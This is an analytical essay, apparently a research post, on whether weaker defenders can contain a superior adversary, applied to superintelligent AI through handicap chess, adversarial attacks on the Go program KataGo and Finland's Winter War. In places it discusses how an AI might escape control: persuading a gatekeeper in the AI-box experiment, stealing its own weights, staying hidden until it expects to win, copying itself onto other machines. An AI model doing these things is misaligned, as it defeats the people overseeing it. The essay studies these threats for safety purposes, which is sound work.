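# Can weaker defenders contain stronger adversaries? Historical cases and what they imply for AI

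## The claim and what would count against it

Artificial superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human minds by a wide margin across most kinds of thinking. The debate about its dangers is mainly about whether such a system would be hostile, or at least indifferent to human survival, and whether anyone could stop it if it were. Some writers hold that only an equal or greater intelligence can defend against a hostile superior one. We call this the superiority thesis.

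If the thesis is true, locks, monitoring, treaties and off-switches are useless against a capable enough system, and effort should go into preventing hostile systems or building friendly ones at least as capable. If it is false, or true only past some point, ordinary defences have a value that someone could try to estimate. Many weaker parties in history have faced stronger ones, and some held out. Whether their experience bears on the thesis depends on how the thesis is stated, and its supporters do not all state it the same way.

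### Where the claim comes from

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early statement of the claim in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The book sorts dangerous technologies into genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and places strong AI under robotics. Kurzweil proposes antiviral medicine and random blood monitoring against engineered disease, and a protective swarm that can replicate fast enough to keep up with self-replicating nanobots. But no purely technical strategy will work against strong AI, Kurzweil writes, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent" whatever measures a lesser intelligence produces (p. 424). That leaves fostering liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that builds the machines, and hoping that the machines adopt those values. Kurzweil concedes that this sounds vague and is "certainly not foolproof".

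A year later Kurzweil (2006) argued that nanobots can guard against rogue viruses, and intelligent technology can guard against rogue nanobots, but nothing can guard against a rogue intelligence greater than our own. Kurzweil also appealed to history, in which the civilisation with the more sophisticated technology "generally has prevailed". This evidence is weaker than the claim it supports, because "generally" allows exceptions and because a society can inherit, buy or steal technology without being any cleverer than its neighbours.

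In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Bill Hibbard (2005) replied that the sentence on page 424 is false if designers build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to circumvent protective measures. He granted that some people will build machines that do not comply, and argued that society should use compliant AIs to help find and eliminate those machines. This is a fair answer to Kurzweil's pessimism about technical strategies, but it does not refute the superiority thesis. The thesis concerns only hostile systems, and a system designed to comply is not hostile. The compliant AIs used for policing would presumably be about as capable as the machines they hunt, and under the thesis defenders need that capability.

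The most prominent recent statement of the claim is the chapter "We'd Lose" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes its comparison of the contest to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern military. The book argues that humans would lose because a superintelligence could find strategies no human anticipates, think thousands of times faster, hold more in memory and copy itself in minutes. The chapter's online companion, *We'd Lose*, is more cautious than its title and calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with such systems "a dicey affair". A further page, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*,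 argues that upgraded humans would do about as well against a superintelligence as cyborg horses built with 1908 technology would have done against the Model T.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for leaving key assumptions undefended, but agrees that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular preference for human welfare would mean "game over". Kraus disagrees, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power.

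Caleb Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, went furthest and argued that no possible world contains a superintelligence under human control. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. If humans control it, at least one human limits what it can do.
3. Whoever limits a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is.
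4. So some human is at least as intelligent as a being that is more intelligent than every human, which is impossible.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the premise that limiting a superintelligence takes equal intelligence. Rudnick admits that no such rule holds for minds in general. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, is surely less intelligent than an ant, yet it invades the ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite down on a leaf. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences and suggests that, past some threshold, a mind can be limited only by one of equal intelligence, but concedes that nobody knows why such a threshold should exist.

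Rudnick supports the claim with an analogy to chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and Rudnick argues that the struggle for control is also a fair game because neither people nor machines can break the laws of physics. But a fair game of chess requires equal pieces as well as shared rules, and the laws of physics don't guarantee people and machines an equal start. Handicap chess exists because a large enough head start lets a weaker player beat a stronger one.

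Rudnick also considers the objection that people might instil a goal in an AI while it is still weak, or that a superintelligence might consent to limits. Rudnick responds by requiring that "significant" control come from human intervention and last as long as the AI does. An instilled goal does not qualify, because a cosmic ray could flip a bit and alter it. This standard is too strict. No prison meets it, and neither would the "super-superintelligence" that Rudnick thinks could control a lesser one, since cosmic rays would strike it as well. At most, the argument rules out guaranteed permanent control. It does not rule out a defence that holds for ten years.

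### Three versions of the thesis

Kurzweil makes the absolute version of the claim, that no defence by a lesser intelligence ever works against a greater one that means harm. One successful defence would refute it. Rudnick's fungus comes close, though someone who holds to Kurzweil's exact words could answer that natural selection, rather than any lesser intelligence, produced the fungus's grip on the ant. A worse problem is that "always find a way" has no deadline, so whenever a defence holds, a supporter can say that the stronger party has not found the way yet. The claim becomes testable only when someone names the harm and the period in advance.

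The parity version holds that defenders hold out only if their combined intelligence exceeds the attackers'. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak illustrates this balance with North Korea, which by the estimate Barak gives has more than 50 bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With its present arms it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a pariah state, ranked 178th in GDP per head. The damage a hostile agent can do therefore depends on its relative power. As a first approximation, Barak measures intelligence in computing power and divides it among attackers, defenders and neutral commerce. Barak expects the present order to survive even an unaligned superintelligence as long as the defenders' share dominates, but writes that "we'd be doomed" if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted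 to destroy humanity.

A little notation makes the commitment plainer. Let *D* be the defenders' total intelligence, *A* the attackers' total, and *k* the units of defence that it takes to offset one unit of attack. Defence holds when

*D* > *k* × *A*.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* allows that AI may shift the safe ratio, so *k* need not be 1. Barak also gives a reason to think that *k* falls for the largest attacks, because killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Barak mostly claims only that dominance is sufficient. The parity version adds a necessary condition, that *k* never drops below 1. A case in which defenders held with clearly less total intelligence would refute that version. If defenders lost despite having clearly more, that would count against Barak's optimism but not against the superiority thesis.

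Cyber defence already depends on rough parity between attackers and defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), holds that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's product-security law, says that AI capable of breaking into systems is also the only thing fast enough to protect them. It reports trials on 23 attack-and-defence battlegrounds, where defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and attacking agents gained initial access at a rate of 28.3%. When successful defence also required keeping services available and stopping every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Attackers and defenders drew on the same capability, so the trials show what happens when the two sides are roughly equal. Testing whether weaker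 defenders can contain stronger attackers would require giving the defenders the weaker model.

The gap version of the claim is that weaker defences sometimes work but fail once the difference in intelligence grows large enough. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people controlling a superintelligence would be "like a fern controlling General Motors". In another episode, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, imagined a system as far above people as people are above ants, and thought that whoever had it would probably hold a decisive advantage over everyone else. Barak's arithmetic looks doubtful when the gap is that large, because greater numbers might not make up for the difference in intelligence.

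This version of the claim deserves the most attention and is the hardest to test. It predicts that a given defence works less often as the capability gap widens, until it hardly works at all. But unless its supporters say roughly how wide that gap is, they can attribute every success to a gap that was too small. A single success is therefore evidence against the claim that containment always fails, but little evidence about larger gaps. A better test would be to try the same defence against increasingly capable opponents. If its success rate did not fall, or if there were a reason in principle why the opponent's ability made no difference, this version would be wrong about that defence, though it might still be right about others.

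### Intelligence, knowledge, resources and access

The word "stronger" covers several advantages, and a party can have one without the others. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has plenty of intelligence but very little access. *Intelligence* is the ability to work out, across many kinds of problem, which actions will achieve a goal; skill is the same ability within one domain, such as chess. *Knowledge* is what a party has already learned, including secrets about its opponent. *Resources* are the means it has, such as soldiers, weapons, money, factories and computers. *Access* is what it can reach and act on, such as a network, a laboratory, a stretch of coast or a person willing to listen.

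Statements of the thesis often combine intelligence with other advantages. MIRI's *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". That definition already assumes military superiority, so it is unsurprising that humanity would lose a war. The example of the 1825 cavalry has a similar flaw. Its officers were about as intelligent as officers today, and they would lose because they lacked two centuries of knowledge and the weapons that came with it. Barak's measure, computing power, is itself a resource.

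The underlying question is how fast an AI could turn intelligence into the other three. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen quickly. They think a superintelligence would extract all the information in existing data, run simulations in place of slow experiments and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that the speed-up could be very large but doubts that inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories would come easily, especially to a system only moderately beyond human level. Defenders can also restrict access directly, without having to outthink the AI at every step. Tighter security around an AI's weights (the numbers that make up the model) makes it harder for the AI to steal a copy of itself, and tighter security at biological laboratories makes it harder to start a pandemic.

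However, there is some evidence that an intelligent adversary can talk its way to access. Rudnick cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box, communicating only by text with a human gatekeeper who would earn $10 for keeping the box shut. Yudkowsky got out in both of the games Rudnick counts, and has not explained how. Two games played for $10 are weak evidence about a guard who believes that lives depend on the decision, but they do show that a barrier that includes a persuadable person is weaker than its design suggests.

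### Defeating, containing and surviving

A weaker party can also succeed in more than one way. It *defeats* an adversary by ending the adversary's ability to keep fighting. It *contains* an adversary by preventing it from causing a specified harm for a specified time, whether or not the adversary remains stronger throughout. It *survives* if it still exists afterwards and can carry on, perhaps after terrible losses.

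People in this debate often argue about different items on this list. "We'd Lose" is about a fight to the finish, Kurzweil's sentence about circumventing measures is about containment, and Barak's heading for the North Korean argument says that humanity can *survive* an unaligned superintelligence. Evidence on one does not settle the others. At Pearl Harbor the United States, much the larger industrial power, failed to contain its attacker, but it survived and won the war. Ants have neither defeated nor contained humanity, but they survive in large numbers.

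Ants survive alongside humans largely because killing them all would take a great deal of effort and serve no human purpose. Humans might not be as safe from a stronger AI. MIRI argues that to an AI with a fixed goal, people who get in its way are obstacles in the same sense as a wall. An AI would have more reason to target people who can switch it off than humans have to target ants, so defenders can't plan on surviving by being beneath notice.

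### Choosing the cases

A dozen cases of weak parties holding out would refute only the absolute version of the thesis, that weak defenders never hold. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, it can't show whether weak defenders hold half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a defence needs to know that rate.

A list of only successes also misleads about causes. Suppose 100 weak states resisted strong neighbours and ten of them held. If nine of those ten were mountainous, and so were 81 of the 90 that fell, then mountains made no difference, because the proportion is nine in ten in both groups. Someone who looked only at the ten that held could wrongly credit the mountains. A defence that held for a century and then collapsed is especially useful to study, because whatever changed may point to the condition the defence had depended on.

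Choosing only defeats is just as misleading. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection of historical analogies for superintelligence, includes the British colonisation of Australia and Hernán Cortés's victory over the Aztec Empire. A reader who saw only such cases would conclude that weaker societies always lose, and would not learn that Europeans didn't conquer much of tropical Africa until centuries after Cortés. However, no collection can include human extinction, so we cannot estimate from history how often defences against it fail.

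Even a fair sample of historical cases is good evidence about gaps in force but only indirect evidence about gaps in intelligence. In nearly every case both sides were human, with much the same range of intelligence, and they differed in numbers, weapons, money, organisation or resistance to disease. For a real gap in intelligence, writers usually turn to other species. The standard comparison is that people are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and people control the future of chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds this "pretty compelling". But humanity also has billions of members, rifles and several thousand years of written knowledge. An unarmed person shut in a cage with a chimpanzee would have few advantages besides intelligence.

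The human cases can still tell us something about AI if we ask how each defence worked. Some weaker sides won by predicting the enemy's next move. That relied on the two sides being about equally intelligent, so there is little reason to expect it to work against a superintelligence. The enemy's intelligence may have mattered much less in cases where the weaker side won because of an ocean, a disease or a commitment that the enemy could not undo.

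## Chess and Go: how large a head start beats a superior player

Chess ratings measure how much more skilled one player is than another, whereas in most contests between a weak side and a strong one, nobody can say exactly how unequal the two were. Chess players have also long evened up lopsided games by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the start, which they call giving odds. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player begins without a queen. We can therefore ask how large a head start makes up for a given difference in skill.

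The standard measure of skill is the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score one point in eleven games, and each further 400 points cuts the expected score roughly tenfold. Masters are rated about 2200, and grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title, have reached at least 2500. The conventional piece values give a rough scale for the head start. A pawn counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 points besides its king.

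### Positions that no skill can save

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that some positions are lost however clever the player is. In his example, a superintelligence a hundred times smarter than any human plays chess with only its king and pawns. Even an unpractised player would beat it by trading piece for piece and cornering the king. Hoel thinks that if the superintelligence started 30 seconds late in the computer strategy game StarCraft, great human players could probably beat it consistently, because a faster mind does not make the game run faster.

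Hoel then applies the argument to a lone agent trying to conquer the earth. The agent would face billions of people and all their armies, and it could not even predict next week's weather. Hoel concludes that no strategy could reliably succeed.

Chess has no luck or hidden information, so if both sides play perfectly, every position has a fixed result, either a win for one side or a draw, and greater skill cannot change it. But humans do not play perfectly. A grandmaster who starts without a knight should lose to a perfect player but will still beat most amateurs. The size of the head start a weaker player needs therefore depends on how well that player can use it.

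The argument is weaker when extended from chess to the real world. One reader of the essay replied that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require a weather forecast. Another thought people were more likely to hand over control willingly than to lose it in a war. Hoel's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the machine starts with almost nothing.

### An amateur against Stockfish

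Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity facing a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur cannot expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal, an amateur rated roughly 1100, tested this argument by playing the engine Stockfish 14, which is rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the human a one in 1.3 million chance of winning.

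When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. They split four games when Stockfish started without its two bishops. With Stockfish missing one rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2%. titotal lost every game when Stockfish was missing only a knight.

titotal won by avoiding wild tactics, leaving no piece unprotected and trading pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material against 30, which is 30% more. If the players trade off all their knights and bishops, the human has 27 points against 18, which is 50% more. Trading also leaves the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with, which limits how much its greater skill can help.

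How much a head start helps may depend on when it comes into play as well as on its point value. Two bishops are nominally worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal did far better when Stockfish was missing two bishops than when it was missing a rook. A rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

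A head start is also worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player just below grandmaster level, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake.

### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this purpose. It looks for the move that does best against the best reply, which is sensible in an even game. But a player who is a queen down will lose to the best replies anyway, and should look for moves that this particular opponent is likely to answer badly. Many readers made this objection to titotal's experiment, and volunteers soon built engines whose results supported it.

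Volunteers worked with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Its ordinary networks did badly in odds games, where they started without some of their pieces, and *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that their play got worse as more pieces were removed. Missing bishops were a particular problem, because the network played as if they were still on the board. The volunteers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine evaluate moves as if its opponent were weaker, and then trained networks specifically for odds games. Kaufman explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network, typically with one side a piece down and the other imitating human play.

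Two matches at knight odds show the effect of that training. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played a version that had contempt but no special network. In December Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with an almost identical rating, played the specially trained one. In games where the human had three minutes plus two seconds per move, Navara scored 4½ points out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Between those matches another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, played the trained network with a longer time limit of 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move. The network won 14 of the 18 games and lost two, according to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024).

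A third improvement changed how the engine thinks. Leela chooses a move by exploring a growing tree of possible continuations. An ordinary search keeps shifting its attention towards the best replies it has found, so the longer it runs, the more its imagined opponent plays like another engine. Every trap then seems to fail. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by freezing the imagined opponent's habits early. If a reply drew three of the first ten looks, the search goes on choosing it 30% of the time, even if it turns out to be a mistake. The engine's own moves still get the full search. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

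| Positions searched per move | Games won, ordinary search | Games won, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computation beyond a certain point made the engine worse at this task, but extra computation helped a great deal once the engine used a realistic model of a fallible opponent.

The odds engines also learned to counter titotal's method by avoiding trades. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

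Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players and a specialist in fast chess, played three of these engines in 2025. At knight odds, with three minutes plus two seconds per move, he won the first of 16 games, drew two and lost 13. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, notes that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% in 80 earlier games without a single win. At rook odds, Nakamura won two games, drew five and lost seven. He drew a match only when he had an extra queen, and those games were bullet chess, in which each player has about a minute for the entire game.

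In a more careful test on 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met the engines at a chess club in Jerusalem. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, with prize money for wins and draws. The engines played at blitz speed, running up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 18 engine wins, 8 draws and 5 human wins in the 31 games at rook odds. The humans' average rating was 2166, so the engine, a rook down, performed like a player rated 2321. The true figure would be higher, because many of the humans were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their real strength. The organisers estimate that, at this speed, a human would need a rating of about 2400 to play the engine evenly at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

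Few of the engine's wins came from obvious human blunders. The engine kept positions complicated, and the humans lost their lead through one serious error and then several small ones. No human won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some lost with scores above 90%.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a 30-game blitz match in which the engine gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Most players would resign in such a position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games, most of them against strong masters. Kaufman therefore allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, had a winning score, 20 to 14.

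These results partly support the gap version of the superiority thesis, which predicts that a given defence works less well as the adversary improves. An extra queen was enough for titotal, who was rated 1100. Leela's developers reckon that a human playing the trained engines at blitz speed needs to be close to international master strength, one title below grandmaster, to break even. But the adversary improved by learning how people go wrong, not by getting stronger at ordinary chess, where Stockfish was already far beyond any human. People who judge a defence by how it fares against a generally brilliant opponent with no practice at beating this kind of defender will therefore overrate the defence.

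### Why thinking time helps the weaker side

Most of the engines' spectacular results came in fast games. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) objected that such games prove little because people playing quickly overlook obvious things. Kaufman agreed that the engines' ratings would drop by several hundred points at long time limits, and the match results are consistent with this. At rook odds, the engine's performance rating was about 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

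The results of two named players at knight odds show the same thing. Nakamura scored 12.5% at blitz. Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, far below Nakamura, played eight games in January 2025 with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five. The thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), where Kaufman posted that result, also reports one-minute games at queen odds. The engine won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with very high bullet ratings, yet Kaufman says the best players can come out ahead with one extra second per move. Totals from open online play may somewhat overstate the engine's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who begin to win consistently either stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on.

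A little more thinking time can matter a lot to a player who starts far ahead, because that player does not need brilliant moves, only to avoid a losing mistake on every move. Suppose a hurried player makes a losing mistake on one move in a hundred. Over 70 moves, about the length of the average human win at queen-for-knight odds, the chance of making none is 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 50%. If more thinking cuts the error rate to one move in a thousand, the chance rises to 93%. These figures are only illustrative, because real mistakes cluster in difficult positions. But they help explain why players writing on Lichess, the site that hosts the engines, recommend calm, simple positions, a safe king and early exchanges, which either make errors rarer or leave fewer moves on which to make them.

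The human players had a time advantage in these games partly because the engine used so little time, about one second per move against Benjamin. It lost two of the first three games of that match. After the first day the team let it search 50% more positions, and it won one and drew four of the remaining games. Five games are too few to show that the change was responsible, but Joshi's table suggests that a well-designed engine would also gain from more time. Chess also protects slower players by making the two sides take turns, so even a very fast engine has to wait for the human to move, which a faster mind would not have to do outside a game.

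### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one at Go

In handicap chess, the weaker side starts with more pieces. Research on Go shows another way to beat a superior player, without a head start on the board. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy groups by filling every empty point next to them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human.

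Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing themselves. The attacking program, which they call the adversary, instead played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could consult that copy's network to predict its reply to each move. The adversary started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

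The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay every human. Training the second adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

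Wang and colleagues' adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats its superhuman opponent by exploiting one flaw. Human experts have exploited the same flaw, using the ring strategy without computer help to beat several superhuman programs consistently. A much weaker player can therefore beat a much stronger one without a head start. However, the adversary needed to practise against an unchanging copy of its opponent, and it could lose any number of practice games.

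The flaw was hard to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun adding ring positions to its training, and the improved program stopped losing to the original adversary. The researchers then trained new adversaries against it. One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another exposed an unrelated flaw in an earlier version, which gave away two stones for no reason.

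The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, an attacker looked for a new exploit and KataGo then learned to resist it. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at the same high search setting. For the third defence, the team built a new program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design had caused the weakness. A retrained adversary beat the new program 78% of the time.

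Patching a known attack takes fairly little computing power. In the nine-round contest, the search for attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. But a patch made for one attack does not protect well against the next variant. KataGo's developer explained why in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. Rings rarely form when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them, and they come in a huge number of forms, depending on the ring's size, the groups inside it and the empty points around it. A human who understands the idea can handle most of these without special study.

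The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Training had by then made the attack harder and increased the computing power it required, but had not removed the vulnerability. The tests cannot show how well current versions would hold up. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, or letting the program update itself while an attacker is still probing it. Such updates would remove the fixed target that all these attacks relied on. A defender trying to exploit a blind spot in a hostile AI would also lack a fixed target, and might get only one attempt.

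### What the board leaves out

Chess and Go have fixed rules that don't allow players to invent new pieces or make the opponent's pieces change sides. titotal points out that the real world has new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent party, so a lead equivalent to 30% more people would certainly not be enough.

Both players also see the whole board and know that the game has begun. In titotal's hopeful scenario, people discover a rogue AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers and the world's armies can act together against it. That would be a much larger advantage than a queen. One reader answered that catching a deceptive AI early is a contest of wits too, and that a capable one would stay hidden until it expected to win. Handicap chess can't show whether people would catch it in time, because the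 weaker side is given its advantage before the first move.

The human players could also lose and try again. titotal needed about 50 games to win once at rook odds, and Xiong came out ahead only after a losing first day. People defending themselves against an AI that could kill them all would not get repeated attempts.

Finally, a chess player cannot bring in pieces from outside the game. The closest equivalent is promotion, in which a pawn that crosses the board becomes a queen, but a human with a material lead can see those pawns advancing and stop them. An AI that began with few resources could try to earn money, recruit helpers or copy itself onto other computers. People would keep a lead as large as the one in titotal's scenario only as long as they could prevent that.

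## Finland in 1939–40 and the record of unequal wars

Unlike a chess player, a large country can bring in fresh forces when a contest goes badly. The Soviet Union did this in the Winter War, which began with its invasion of Finland on 30 November 1939 and lasted 105 days. Finland, with 3.7 million people, stopped the first attack. In February 1940 a better-prepared second attack broke its main defensive line. Finland gave up about 9% of its territory for peace but stayed independent. The Soviet advantage was in force, meaning soldiers, weapons and the population to replace losses.

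### Two armies and very few roads

The Soviet government said it wanted to protect Leningrad, which lay 32 kilometres from the Finnish border. In October 1939 it asked Finland to move the border back on the Karelian Isthmus, between the Gulf of Finland and Lake Ladoga. It also wanted several islands and a military base at Hanko, on the Finnish coast, and offered about twice as much land further north in return. Finland refused.

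The United States Military Academy's *The Soviet-Finnish War, 1939-1940* (1948), a short account for cadets, puts the Soviet invasion force at 30 divisions, with about 500,000 men, 2,000 tanks and 800 aircraft. Later estimates go as high as 760,000 men and 3,880 aircraft. Finland had between 300,000 and 340,000 soldiers, 32 tanks, a little over 100 aircraft and enough ammunition and fuel for 19 to 60 days. The Soviets therefore had at most about two and a half times as many soldiers in the field, but a far greater lead in tanks, aircraft and reserves at home.

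Much of this equipment was hard to use in Finland. Lakes and swamps cover about 15% of the country, and dense forest covers 60% of the dry land. An army could cross most of the 1,340-kilometre border only along a handful of unpaved roads. The northern Soviet armies relied on one largely single-track railway for supplies, 50 to 150 miles behind the border.

A Soviet military pamphlet of 1937 described Finnish soldiers as experienced skiers who trained for winter war among their lakes and forests. Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of the general staff, expected a long fight. Stalin overruled the cautious planners because he expected Finnish workers to welcome the Red Army. Only 13 of the 30 Soviet divisions went to the Karelian Isthmus, the natural invasion route. Many of the Soviet soldiers were reservists in cotton uniforms, without warm boots.

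### Suomussalmi and the Raate road

Two Soviet divisions tried to cut Finland in half across its narrow middle. The 163rd Division took the village of Suomussalmi on 7 December. The 44th Division followed along a dirt road from Raate, near the border, with about 50 tanks. Colonel Hjalmar Siilasvuo, who commanded the Finnish defence, had 11,500 men by Christmas.

A division on a single road through forest can use only a fraction of its weapons. The Soviet 44th Division formed a column nearly 20 miles long, and only the units at its head could fire at whatever blocked the way. Two Finnish infantry companies with a few extra mortars and guns held a ridge between two lakes and stopped the division. The Soviet soldiers had several hundred pairs of skis but no training, so even the infantry could not go more than a few hundred yards from the road. Finnish skiers watched the column constantly and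 raided it along its whole length. The raids convinced its commander, Alexey Vinogradov, that he faced a much larger force. He ordered his men to dig in while the Finns shattered the 163rd Division six to eight miles ahead.

Siilasvuo had meanwhile sent a truck with a snowplough across a chain of frozen lakes to make a winter road parallel to the Soviet column. In earlier fighting, Finnish attacks through the forest had failed when they went more than about three miles around an enemy's flank, because supplies and artillery support could not keep up. The ice road allowed large attacks 15 miles behind the head of the column. On the night of 1 January, a battalion of about a thousand men reached the Raate road and overran a Soviet artillery unit whose guns all pointed west, along the road. More battalions cut the road in other places over the following days. The Finns called each trapped section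 a *motti*, their word for a stack of firewood ready for chopping. They slept in heated tents, while Soviet soldiers froze to death in holes in the snow. The Finns also targeted the Soviet field kitchens, and captured or destroyed all 55.

By 7 January the 44th Division could no longer fight. Vinogradov escaped through the forest, but talvisota.fi's *The Battle of Raate Road 1940* records that a Soviet military court had him shot in front of his troops. By a conservative Finnish estimate, the Soviets lost 22,500 men in the two battles, while the Finns lost about 2,700.

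The forest was partly a passive barrier, meaning one that works without the defender having to outthink the attacker. It would have kept the tanks on the road however clever their commander was. But snow and trees slow everyone, and they favoured the Finns because the Finns could ski, had the right tents and knew how to build roads on ice. The defence also benefited from Vinogradov's mistake. A commander who knew that two companies stood in his way would probably have attacked much harder. Even so, the Finns could not destroy every Soviet force they surrounded, and one division north of Lake Ladoga held out until the end of the war.

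### How the Red Army broke through

The Finns relied on the Mannerheim Line to defend the Isthmus, but it was weaker than its reputation. It consisted mostly of trenches and other earthworks, with 96 concrete strongholds and many anti-tank obstacles. It still withstood the Soviet attacks in December.

The Soviet command then stopped attacking and reorganised. Semyon Timoshenko agreed to take over on condition that he could use Shaposhnikov's original plan, a concentrated assault on the Isthmus. Better troops replaced the reservists, and the number of divisions there rose from 13 to 24. From 1 February, the Soviets alternated bombardments and infantry assaults day and night to exhaust the defenders, who had few reserves. Tanks pushed rollers to set off mines and pulled armoured sledges full of soldiers. Between 11 and 13 February, the Red Army broke through near the village of Summa. By March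 the cold, which had earlier helped destroy the 44th Division, had frozen the sea hard enough for Soviet troops to walk across part of the Gulf of Finland and get around the next Finnish line, at the city of Viipuri.

Terrain thus protected most of the border, but the war was decided on the stretch where the Soviets could supply a large army from Leningrad. The United States Military Academy criticises the first Soviet commander for not massing his forces there from the start. The Red Army took about six weeks from Timoshenko's appointment to correct the mistake. It improved by adapting to this particular opponent, as did the chess engines that learned to play a queen down.

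### Did Finland contain the Soviet Union?

Soon after the war, Finland's prime minister reported 60,000 casualties, including 18,000 killed, and the Soviet premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, admitted to 48,795 killed and 158,836 wounded. Later counts are higher, especially for the Soviet Union, with about 26,000 Finns and 127,000 to 168,000 Soviet soldiers dead or missing. Including the wounded and sick, Soviet casualties were roughly five times Finland's.

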